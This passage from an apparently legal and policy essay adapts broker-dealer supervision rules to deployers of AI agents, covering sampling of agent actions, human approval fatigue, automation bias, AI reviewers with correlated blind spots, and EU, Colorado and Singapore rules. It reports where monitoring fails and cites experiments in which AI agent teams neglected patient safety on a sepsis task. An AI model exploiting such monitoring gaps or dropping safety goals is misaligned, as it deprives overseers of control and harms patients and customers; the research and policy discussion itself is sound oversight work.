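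The off-channel messaging cases support part of this argument. Brokerages must keep records of their business communications. Written policies at the firms involved prohibited discussing business on unapproved apps, but staff used WhatsApp and personal text messages anyway. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that the practice had been widespread since at least 2018 and agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. Managing directors and senior supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the policy, had broken it themselves.

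The SEC then found the same problem across the industry. In September 2022 it announced settlements totaling more than $1.1 billion with sixteen firms, including most of the largest on Wall Street. By late 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and collected over $2 billion in penalties. By then the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had imposed more than another $1 billion.

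Some firms penalized employees as well as issuing new manuals. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Morgan Stanley had financially penalized employees for using unapproved apps, in some cases by more than $1 million. Many of the settlements required a consultant to review how the firm stored messages from personal phones and disciplined people who broke the rules. The SEC also began to reward firms that came forward. In September 2024 it imposed no penalty on Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank that had reported its own violations and fixed them.

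The usual reply to Krawiec is that the statutory defense doesn't protect a firm whose policy nobody follows. These firms had written policies, but the SEC still charged them with failure to supervise as well as with missing records, and they paid some of the largest record-keeping penalties ever imposed.

But the reply depends on somebody checking, and in this case the checks took years to work. FINRA typically examines more than half of its member firms each year, and chief executives certified their firms' compliance processes throughout this period. But an examiner reading a firm's stored emails would not see a conversation on a private phone. The firms also had little reason to look for these conversations, because finding them would mostly have created evidence against the firm, as Arlen and Kraakman's argument about monitoring implies.

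Krawiec's criticism is therefore right about what firms will do when left alone, and the defense answers it well only where inspectors can find out what happens. To do that, they need information from outside the records that the firm chooses to keep. The messaging cases are weaker evidence about harm to customers, because the SEC didn't have to show that any customer had lost money.

### Recent enforcement and arbitration figures

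Regulators' own statistics are even harder to interpret. FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives these totals for all types of violation:

| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines and disgorgement (millions) | Restitution ordered (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | $60.7 | $25.2 |
| 2021 | 782 | $97.9 | $47.0 |
| 2022 | 743 | $64.4 | $26.2 |
| 2023 | 610 | $103.2 | $7.5 |
| 2024 | 730 | $75.6 | $24.0 |

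The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counts cases differently and gets lower totals. It counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but they would have fallen by 15 percent without one case. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports that in that case FINRA fined two Robinhood brokerages $26 million for supervisory failures and breaches of anti-money-laundering rules.

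Fewer cases might mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard. In InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, Brian Rubin, who helped write the Eversheds Sutherland analysis, attributes the decline partly to a strong stock market and a shrinking number of firms and representatives. When markets rise, fewer customers have losses to complain about, even if their brokers gave them bad advice. Other lawyers, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026), see "a significant reining-in" of FINRA's enforcement program.

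Arbitration claims have similar problems. FINRA's arbitration system received 2,893 new cases in 2021, many from customers and others from disputes within the industry. Failure to supervise is regularly among the most common allegations in customers' cases. But a customer can make several allegations, and has good reason to include this one because the firm can usually pay more than the broker. The number of such claims is therefore a poor measure of how often supervision failed.

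FINRA could produce much better evidence by choosing some branches at random for extra inspections and comparing them with the rest. The inspections would uncover old misconduct and make the inspected branches look worse at first, so the comparison would have to count only misconduct that began after the inspections ended.

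## Can anyone reasonably supervise thousands of AI agents?

The evidence that supervisors affect misconduct comes from people supervising people. Dean Witter's branch manager in Hayward had about 24 account executives and could learn how each one worked. A deployer can't get to know thousands of agents, and asking people to approve each action works badly even with one agent. The deployer can still supervise its agents, mainly by testing them, limiting them automatically and checking samples of their work.

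### Which assumptions no longer hold?

Broker supervision assumes that a reviewer can roughly keep up with the activity under review. Two thousand agents that each take 500 actions a day produce a million actions daily, far too many for people to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues for Australia's industry department, lists among the dangers of such systems that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

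Supervisors of brokers also rely on differences between people. A minority of advisers commit most of the misconduct, so a branch manager can watch those with bad records more closely. Copies of an agent with the same model, instructions and access have the same weaknesses. If one copy misunderstands the rule on early-withdrawal fees, the others probably will too, whereas a brokerage's 2,000 human representatives would rarely all make the same mistake at once.

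An agent also has no job or license to lose, and replacing it with an identical copy changes nothing. To improve the agent's behavior, the deployer has to change its model, its instructions or what it can access.

Software gives a supervisor some powers that a branch manager never had. A deployer can route an agent's messages and actions through systems that record all of them, while Wall Street's bankers could move their conversations to private phones. The deployer can also test the agent on ten thousand simulated customer conversations before it serves real customers, and the results apply to every identical copy. If the deployer finds a fault, it can stop or correct all the copies at once, whereas retraining 2,000 representatives would take weeks and some would ignore the training.

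Many deployers don't yet use these powers. Only 20 percent of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) said they logged or audited what their AI coding agents did. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten specialists in AI governance, who described companies with thousands of agents that nobody monitored. The specialists wanted an inventory of agents and their owners first, since a company can't switch off agents it doesn't know it has. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, but the need for an inventory is hard to dispute.

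Testing has limits too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build agents to handle situations nobody has specified, so no tester can list everything an agent might do. A correction that reaches every copy can also spread a new mistake, as happened when Knight Capital's staff removed the new code from seven working servers.

### What can a sample find?

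Firms already review much of their brokers' correspondence by sampling, because nobody can read all of it. How well sampling works for AI agents depends on how many violations there are and how much harm each one does.

Suppose a deployer's agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations, and a reviewer recognizes every violation in a random sample. A 1 percent sample has a 99 percent chance of missing any particular violation, so its chance of including at least one of the ten is about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99^10). A 10 percent sample raises that chance to about 65 percent but takes ten times the work.

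A flaw shared by many copies is much easier to discover. If it causes 1,000 violations in a million actions, a 1 percent sample will contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 20,000. However, each violation has only a 1 percent chance of being sampled, so the first one the reviewer sees is on average the hundredth to occur. About one time in twenty, the reviewer sees none of the first 300.

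| Share of actions reviewed | Chance of finding any of 10 violations | Chance of finding any of 1,000 violations | Average position of the first violation found, if there are 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | Over 99.99% | 100th |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | 10th |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 2nd |

These figures assume that someone reads each sampled action immediately. If the million actions are spread evenly over a day, the hundredth violation comes after about 2.4 hours. If the reviewers read the sample the next day, all 1,000 violations will already have happened. Even a 1 percent sample contains 10,000 actions, which would occupy 21 people for a working day at a minute each.

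When a reviewer finds one customer who got the wrong fee, a deployer with a complete log can search it for everyone else who asked about that fee, correct the agents and refund the difference. Sampling is therefore good enough for mistakes that recur, do little harm each time and are easy to reverse.

To judge whether the harm is small enough, a deployer can multiply the cost of one violation by the number it expects before the first discovery. With a 1 percent sample, that number is about 100, so $30 fee errors would cost customers about $3,000, which the deployer could repay. Mistaken transfers of $50,000 would cost $5 million, and the recipients might not give it back. The deployer needs to block such transfers, for example with a limit the agent can't change. It also needs to block acts that would be unacceptable even once, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records. A sample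 would probably miss a single deletion, and finding it wouldn't restore the records.

Reviewers can find more violations by choosing which messages to read than by sampling at random. If 8 of the 10 violations are among 500 messages that mention returns or guarantees, someone who reads all 500 will find those 8. A random 10 percent sample takes twice as much reading and finds one on average. The deployer still needs a small random sample of everything else, in case it has overlooked a risky category.

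### Do people read what they approve?

When an automatic limit can't separate good actions from bad ones, the usual solution is to have a person approve each action first. Most of the evidence on how this works comes from coding agents, which often ask permission before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 percent of its coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this number doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and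 about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. People are probably more careful with their own work, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

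People seem to review requests more carefully when the requests are informative. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

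In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent did so, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show what caused the difference, but it gives little reason to think that warning reviewers about past incidents is enough.

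In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that people may keep approving the same kind of action out of fatigue, so software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Experienced users may adapt to the volume of requests more sensibly. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This resembles risk-based review, though it depends on the user noticing that something is wrong.

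Setting rules in advance may not relieve people of these decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40 percent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about.

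Some of those approvals were reasonable, because people are free to buy themselves a lounge pass. An employee who approves an agent's dealings with a customer has less excuse, since the customer bears the consequences. The lesson for deployers is to write rules that decide in advance whether an action is allowed. An "ask" rule mostly postponed the decision to a moment when people were inclined to say yes, whereas a "never" rule blocked every action it covered.

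### Does a closer look help?

Someone who does examine an agent's work may still trust it too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI.

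In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. In one task, the agent wrote a function that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The function passed the standard checks, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero.

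Participants fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 attempts, although they did some checking beyond the standard tests in 65 of the 71. Much of that checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again, and in five cases participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it. In 79 percent of the failures where participants rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

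Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants who called themselves advanced Python programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, and beginners fixed 17 percent. An obvious failure also made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so this result needs repeating.

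Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy dropped their own answer to follow incorrect AI advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and they were not noticeably more willing to accept correct advice.

This weakens the sampling results, which assumed that reviewers recognize every violation they see. If they recognized only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, a 1 percent sample would have a 1.4 percent chance of finding at least one of ten violations, instead of 9.6 percent. With the shared flaw, reviewers would make their first discovery at about the 735th violation on average, instead of the hundredth. A person calmly reading a log should do better than someone approving commands mid-project, but the deployer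 can't know how much better without measuring it.

An organization that deploys AI agents can measure how well its reviewers catch violations by planting known ones among the items they review and counting how many they find, much as Anthropic's experiment did. The catch rate would also help with Shavell's problem that courts can't observe how attentively someone works.

### Can AI review AI?

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well early and late in a session. The human testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored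 100 percent. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Using another copy of the same model to supervise an AI agent looks a lot like the self-supervision that Rule 3110 prohibits. That prohibition is mainly about conflicts of interest. A model doesn't earn a bonus, but it can be bad at noticing its own mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research by Tsui on 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning. The models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that appeared to come from elsewhere. Their average "blind spot" rate was 64.5 percent. Newer reasoning models may do better. It may also help to have the model review the work in a new session, where nothing marks the work as its own.

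Running the same model a second time can find defects that the first review missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reported a 52.2 percent overlap between the defects found in two reviews by the same model. That figure includes only defects that at least one review found, so it doesn't show how many both missed.

A reviewer from another company isn't fully independent either. The same paper cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If every question had four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, even after allowing for accuracy.

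*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate how much the models' blind spots overlap, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

None of this research measures how often a reviewing model misses violations by another company's agent, which deployers need to know. That rate could differ greatly from the reviewer's miss rate in tests. Suppose an agent sends a million messages, 10,000 of them misleading, and its AI reviewer missed 10 percent of misleading messages in tests. At that rate, 1,000 misleading messages would reach customers. But if the tests used examples written by people, and the reviewer misses 60 percent of this agent's misleading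 messages, 6,000 would.

An AI version of the self-supervision bar should therefore address errors as well as conflicts of interest. The reviewer should work in a separate session, preferably on a different model, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the reviewer's instructions. The deployer should also test the reviewer on mistakes this agent has made. For the worst outcomes, a simple cap on payments is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

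### Teams of agents with nobody in charge

Salomon's executives all knew about Paul Mozer's false bid, and each expected somebody else to deal with it. Teams of AI agents can fail in a similar way. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but did worse on safety and ethics.

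Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between them, knowing that a missed case would be fatal. Some runs used a single agent, and others used a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

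With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models.

The explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders in a team tended to stick to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. In a statistical model covering all five Claude models, these three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The researchers observed this behavior but didn't control it, so the result isn't proof.

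Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap, whether each coder had a dedicated reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everyone. Telling the reviewers to concentrate on safety didn't fix this, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, worked better. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work raised it by 15 points. The two together raised it by 32 points, more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent, and only this combination worked reliably across models.

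The results were weaker when agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest here, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Adding only a safety lead made almost no difference on average, but adding both the lead and the specification closed about two-thirds of the gap. Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised their scores above the single agent's.

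The sepsis result supports FINRA's advice that a committee can't replace a named supervisor, because making all eight coders responsible didn't reliably close the gap. But the safety lead in these experiments was an AI agent, so the deployer would still need to name a person.

### Could experiments define "reasonable"?

Findings like these could help define "reasonable supervision" before anything goes wrong, as critics of the SEC have asked. A regulator could announce, for example, that it expects every team of agents to have a safety lead and a written safety specification, but current evidence doesn't justify making this a fixed requirement. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and a lead that helped greatly on one task did almost nothing by itself on another. New models also appear every few months, faster than FINRA can usually change its rules.

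A more durable rule would require deployers to test their own arrangements and keep the results. A hospital that uses a team of agents could give the same work to a single agent and compare the two. Thirty runs of each would be enough to reveal a gap of 59 points. But if the results varied as much as the sepsis results did, the margin of error would be about 14 points, and the hospital could easily miss a gap of 10. It would need more runs if a 10-point gap would hurt patients.

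A regulator could ask firms what share of planted violations their human and AI reviewers catch, and set a higher standard where mistakes do more harm. Firms would be tempted to plant easy violations, for the same reasons Krawiec expected them to buy cosmetic compliance programs. An examiner could prevent this by supplying some of the violations without warning. This would also partly solve the hindsight problem, because the examiner would judge the system on cases whose answers the firm didn't know in advance, rather than on the one case that went wrong.

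Some uses of agents would fail such a test. The agent's mistakes might be irreversible and too varied for an automatic limit to block, and reviewers might miss most of the mistakes planted to test them. The reasonable course would then be to run fewer agents, or to run them slowly enough for people to check their work properly.

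## What would the duty require of other organizations?

A hypothetical retailer runs 500 AI agents, of which 300 answer customers' questions, 150 decide refund requests and 50 order stock from suppliers. A software vendor built the agents on another company's model, and the retailer wrote their instructions. No law makes the retailer supervise its agents the way a brokerage supervises its representatives. If one did, most of FINRA's requirements would carry over with little trouble.

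### Supervising 500 agents

The retailer would start with an inventory of its agents, recording each agent's task and model version, the systems it can reach, and who last changed its instructions. The refund agents share a general policy, but each handles one product line and has a page of extra rules for that line.

Each entry would also name a human supervisor. The head of customer service could supervise the agents that deal with customers, and a purchasing manager could supervise those that buy stock. The retailer would not let a manager whose bonus rises when refunds fall supervise refund agents, because that would create the kind of conflict of interest that Rule 3110 forbids.

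The supervisors would then write down the limits. A refund agent might pay out at most $300 per request and $10,000 a day, and a stock agent might need a person's approval for an order above $20,000 or from a new supplier. The payment and ordering systems would automatically block anything over these limits, which Knight Capital's monitoring screen could not do. People would review samples of the answers to questions and ordinary refund decisions, since these are too numerous to approve individually and mostly easy to correct.

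Before releasing an agent or changing its instructions, the retailer would test it on past cases for which staff know the right answers. It would keep a list of red flags that a supervisor must follow up, such as repeated complaints about one agent, a jump in its refusals, or a stock agent that suddenly favors one supplier. It would record every decision, along with the model version and instructions in use at the time. Once a year, someone outside customer service and purchasing would plant errors for the reviewers to find, then report to the chief executive how many the reviewers missed.

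### A month of wrong refusals

The retailer accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. In March, an employee rewrites the page of rules for the agent that handles shoe returns, and the new wording leads the agent to count the 30 days from the order date. The agent decides 100 requests a day and normally refuses 10. It now refuses 20, half of them wrongly. After 30 days, 300 customers have each lost a $60 refund, a total of $18,000.

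None of the spending limits would stop a wrongly refused refund, because refusing it saves the retailer money. A firm that designs its controls to protect itself will tend to miss such harms. The duty would also have to cover harm to customers, as FINRA's rules do.

The retailer's overall figures wouldn't help much either. Its refund agents refuse about 1,500 requests a day between them, and ten more would be within the normal variation. But the shoe agent's refusals doubled, so a chart for each agent would have shown the problem within days.

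The retailer would probably find a wrong refusal sooner by sampling each agent's refusals than by sampling all refund decisions. A random 1 percent of all decisions would, on average, first include a wrong refusal after about ten days. If reviewers read five refusals from each agent every week, they would have a 97 percent chance of seeing a wrong one in the first week. They would read 750 refusals a week, which would take about 25 hours at two minutes each. They would have to check the delivery date, because a refusal that cites the 30-day rule looks correct on its own.

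The easiest precaution was to test the new wording. One request in ten now gets the wrong answer, so rerunning 50 past shoe returns would have had a better than 99 percent chance of exposing the mistake. Asking for this test doesn't rely on hindsight, because anyone who changes the rules for refunds has an obvious reason to check how the change affects them.

Suppose the retailer did run the test, but used only orders that had arrived the next day, so the error didn't show. Its reviewers found the problem a week later, and it repaid everyone. That looks like reasonable supervision, even though about 70 customers got a wrong answer. Taking a full month to find the problem would be much harder to excuse. It would be inexcusable if three customers had complained in the first week that they were within 30 days of delivery, and an employee had paid them without asking why the agent had refused.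 Those complaints, like the tip about Dean Turner at Dean Witter, would have been specific and easy to check.

The retailer should pay the customers however well it supervised the agent. It promised refunds within 30 days of delivery and broke that promise, so they have a contract claim. Blaming the software is unlikely to work as a defense. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

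But few people will fight a large company over $60. If one in ten complains and gets the money, the retailer pays $1,800 and keeps $16,200. Liability for each refusal therefore gives the retailer, like the deployer that saved money by not monitoring, little reason to look for the other customers it owes. Under a supervisory duty, a regulator could require the retailer to search its records for everyone the agent wrongly refused and repay all 300.

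### What the law requires in December 2026

The new statutes closest to such a duty have not taken effect and would probably do little for these customers if they had.

The EU's AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to trained people with enough authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed these duties until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

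The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary refunds. But under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. If the retailer sells in Europe, its duties could therefore depend more on what its vendor wrote in those documents than on what its agents do.

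Gardhouse and colleagues make two criticisms of these articles. One is that providers must specify oversight measures, but nothing clearly requires deployers to carry them out. This seems a little too pessimistic. If the provider's instructions call for reviewing a sample of refusals each week, a deployer that never does so is not following them. Still, the provider decides how demanding the instructions are and has a commercial reason to keep them light.

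The other criticism is that Article 14 assumes people can understand what an agent is doing in real time and halt or reverse it. Agents may act too fast for that, and several may be interacting. An automatic stop button works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and an irreversible act may leave none.

The retailer could easily stop its shoe agent by cutting off its access to the refund system, and could reverse the refusals by paying the refunds. Its difficulty was noticing the problem, which a stop button doesn't help with. The criticism applies more fully to the stock agents, because a supplier may have shipped the goods before anyone reads the order. Limits on what those agents can order therefore matter more than having a person watch them.

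Colorado has moved away from judging the deployer's system. Its 2024 AI law would have required risk-management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care, but the state repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the replacement omits all three requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead focuses on what people are told and can ask for when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them. After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can ask for help correcting wrong data and for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output.

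This is a good definition of human review, given how often people approve whatever an agent proposes. But the Colorado law covers only education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The law would apply to the retailer if its agents decided who could get a store credit card, but it doesn't apply when they refuse to refund a pair of shoes.

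The law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the starting date. The state held a hearing on the detailed rules on October 26, as announced in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

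Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its government in January 2026, is the closest of these to the broker-dealer model. It advises organizations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and help users understand their own responsibilities. The retailer could use it almost as a checklist, but it is voluntary, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own.

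Common-law negligent supervision already applies in the US, and the amount of supervision required depends on the context, as Gabison and Xian explain. A court would look at both the retailer's oversight and the resulting harm. But nobody can sue before harm occurs, so the doctrine doesn't address a bad system that hasn't yet caused any. US courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the shoe customers would do better to sue for breach of contract.

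| Law or guidance | In force in December 2026? | Does it cover the refunds? | What does it judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, delayed to 2027 and 2028 | Probably not, unless the agent counts as high-risk | The system: its design and how the deployer oversees it |
| Colorado's 2026 law | No, it starts on January 1, 2027 | No | Mainly how the deployer treats people affected by individual decisions |
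| Singapore's framework | Published, but voluntary | Yes | The system |
| Negligent supervision | Yes | Possibly, but financial losses are hard to recover | Both: unreasonable oversight that led to harm |

### Who supervises when several companies control the agent?

So far the retailer has been at fault because its employee wrote the instructions. Suppose instead that the wrong refusals began when the model's developer released an update. The developer understands the model but has never seen the retailer's refund policy, and the vendor that connected the model to the refund system may know little about either. The retailer can see which customers its agent refuses but not what changed in the model. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, model developers can't anticipate every risk that appears once someone builds and deploys an agent using their model.

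A workable rule is that each company supervises what it can change, and the deployer supervises the result. The developer would test its update and warn its customers in advance. The vendor would check that its software still worked with the new version, and the retailer would rerun its past refund requests. If nobody had told the retailer about the update, it would have a good defense to a charge of poor supervision, at least until complaints arrived. It would still owe the customers their refunds but could try to recover the money from the vendor.

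Holding the retailer, as the deployer, responsible for the result resembles how FINRA treats software that a brokerage buys. The customers dealt with the retailer and may never have heard of the other two companies. The retailer also chose the vendor and can negotiate for advance notice of updates, a right to test them, and compensation if they go wrong.

The weakness of this approach is that a small retailer has little bargaining power. Gardhouse and colleagues cite US experience in which software suppliers passed risks on to users who could not control them. Colorado law deals with part of the problem by requiring developers to tell deployers about known limitations and harmful uses, and to notify them of material updates within a reasonable time. In discrimination cases, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. Neither can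 use a contract to make the other pay for its own part in the discrimination, unless the deployer used the technology in a way the developer did not intend. Legislators could extend these provisions to other kinds of harm, since an unannounced update can also cost people money.

Responsibility can also shift to a deployer that puts its agent to a new use. If the retailer had its customer-service agents rank job applicants, the EU would treat the retailer as the provider of a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider would have to supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give the retailer access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. Shifting responsibility to the retailer is sensible because whoever changes an agent's job may be the only one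 who knows about the change.

Users also have some control over what an agent does. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version, with a second AI agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but a retailer still can't supervise its customers. It can only limit what they can persuade an agent to do, and test the agent with people who are trying to cheat it.

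### What finance has and other industries lack

FINRA's rules depend on institutions that the retailer's industry doesn't have. Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because a firm must be a member to do business as a broker-dealer, whereas the retailer needs nobody's permission to run AI agents.

Card payments show how a private body could fill some of this gap. Card networks use contracts to make merchants follow a common data-security standard. The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, while many small ones can assess themselves with a questionnaire. Card networks or online marketplaces could set similar conditions for AI agents that spend or refund money. However, they would mostly protect themselves, and a card network loses very little money when an agent wrongly refuses a refund.

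The lack of examiners is harder to make up for. Colorado's legislature budgeted $46,190 for the law department to implement the state's new law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would take four-tenths of one employee's time. That is enough to respond to some complaints, but hardly enough to examine deployers across the state. Colorado could repeat the problems that followed when investment advisers moved to poorly funded state regulators.

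Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible and the violation was not knowing or repeated. The office has also said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to a US Chamber of Commerce letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). But poor supervision is rarely intentional. The month of wrong refusals, for example, began with a clumsy sentence that nobody tested.

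Licensing supervisors matters less. An exam for everyone who supervises a refund agent would cost a lot and go out of date quickly. A regulator can get most of the benefit by requiring a named supervisor who knows the agent's instructions and has the power to switch it off.

Disciplinary records would be more useful. A retailer choosing a refund agent has no equivalent of BrokerCheck where it could learn that the same product wrongly denied refunds at three other shops. A public record would have to cover the vendor, the product and the model version, because an individual agent may be one of thousands of copies. It would also go out of date quickly, since a new version may fix old faults and add new ones.

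Finally, brokerage customers can take their claims to FINRA arbitration, but its formal hearings are too elaborate for a $60 refund. Shoppers who paid by card can often dispute the charge through their bank, which is cheaper and quicker. Those disputes would also be a useful red flag for the retailer because they come from outside the system that made the mistake.

### What can a small deployer afford?

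A florist with one AI agent, like a one-person brokerage, can't afford an independent reviewer, but Colorado's law applies to deployers of every size, including nonprofits. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on January 1, 2027. Those rules cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

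A supervisory duty should depend mainly on what the agent can do, so neither approach is quite right. A small business can cause serious harm with an agent that has access to customers' bank details, while a large one may use its agents only to suggest gift ideas. If the florist's agent can only answer questions and take orders up to $200, it could be reasonable for the owner to do no more than keep the records, read ten conversations a week and follow up complaints.

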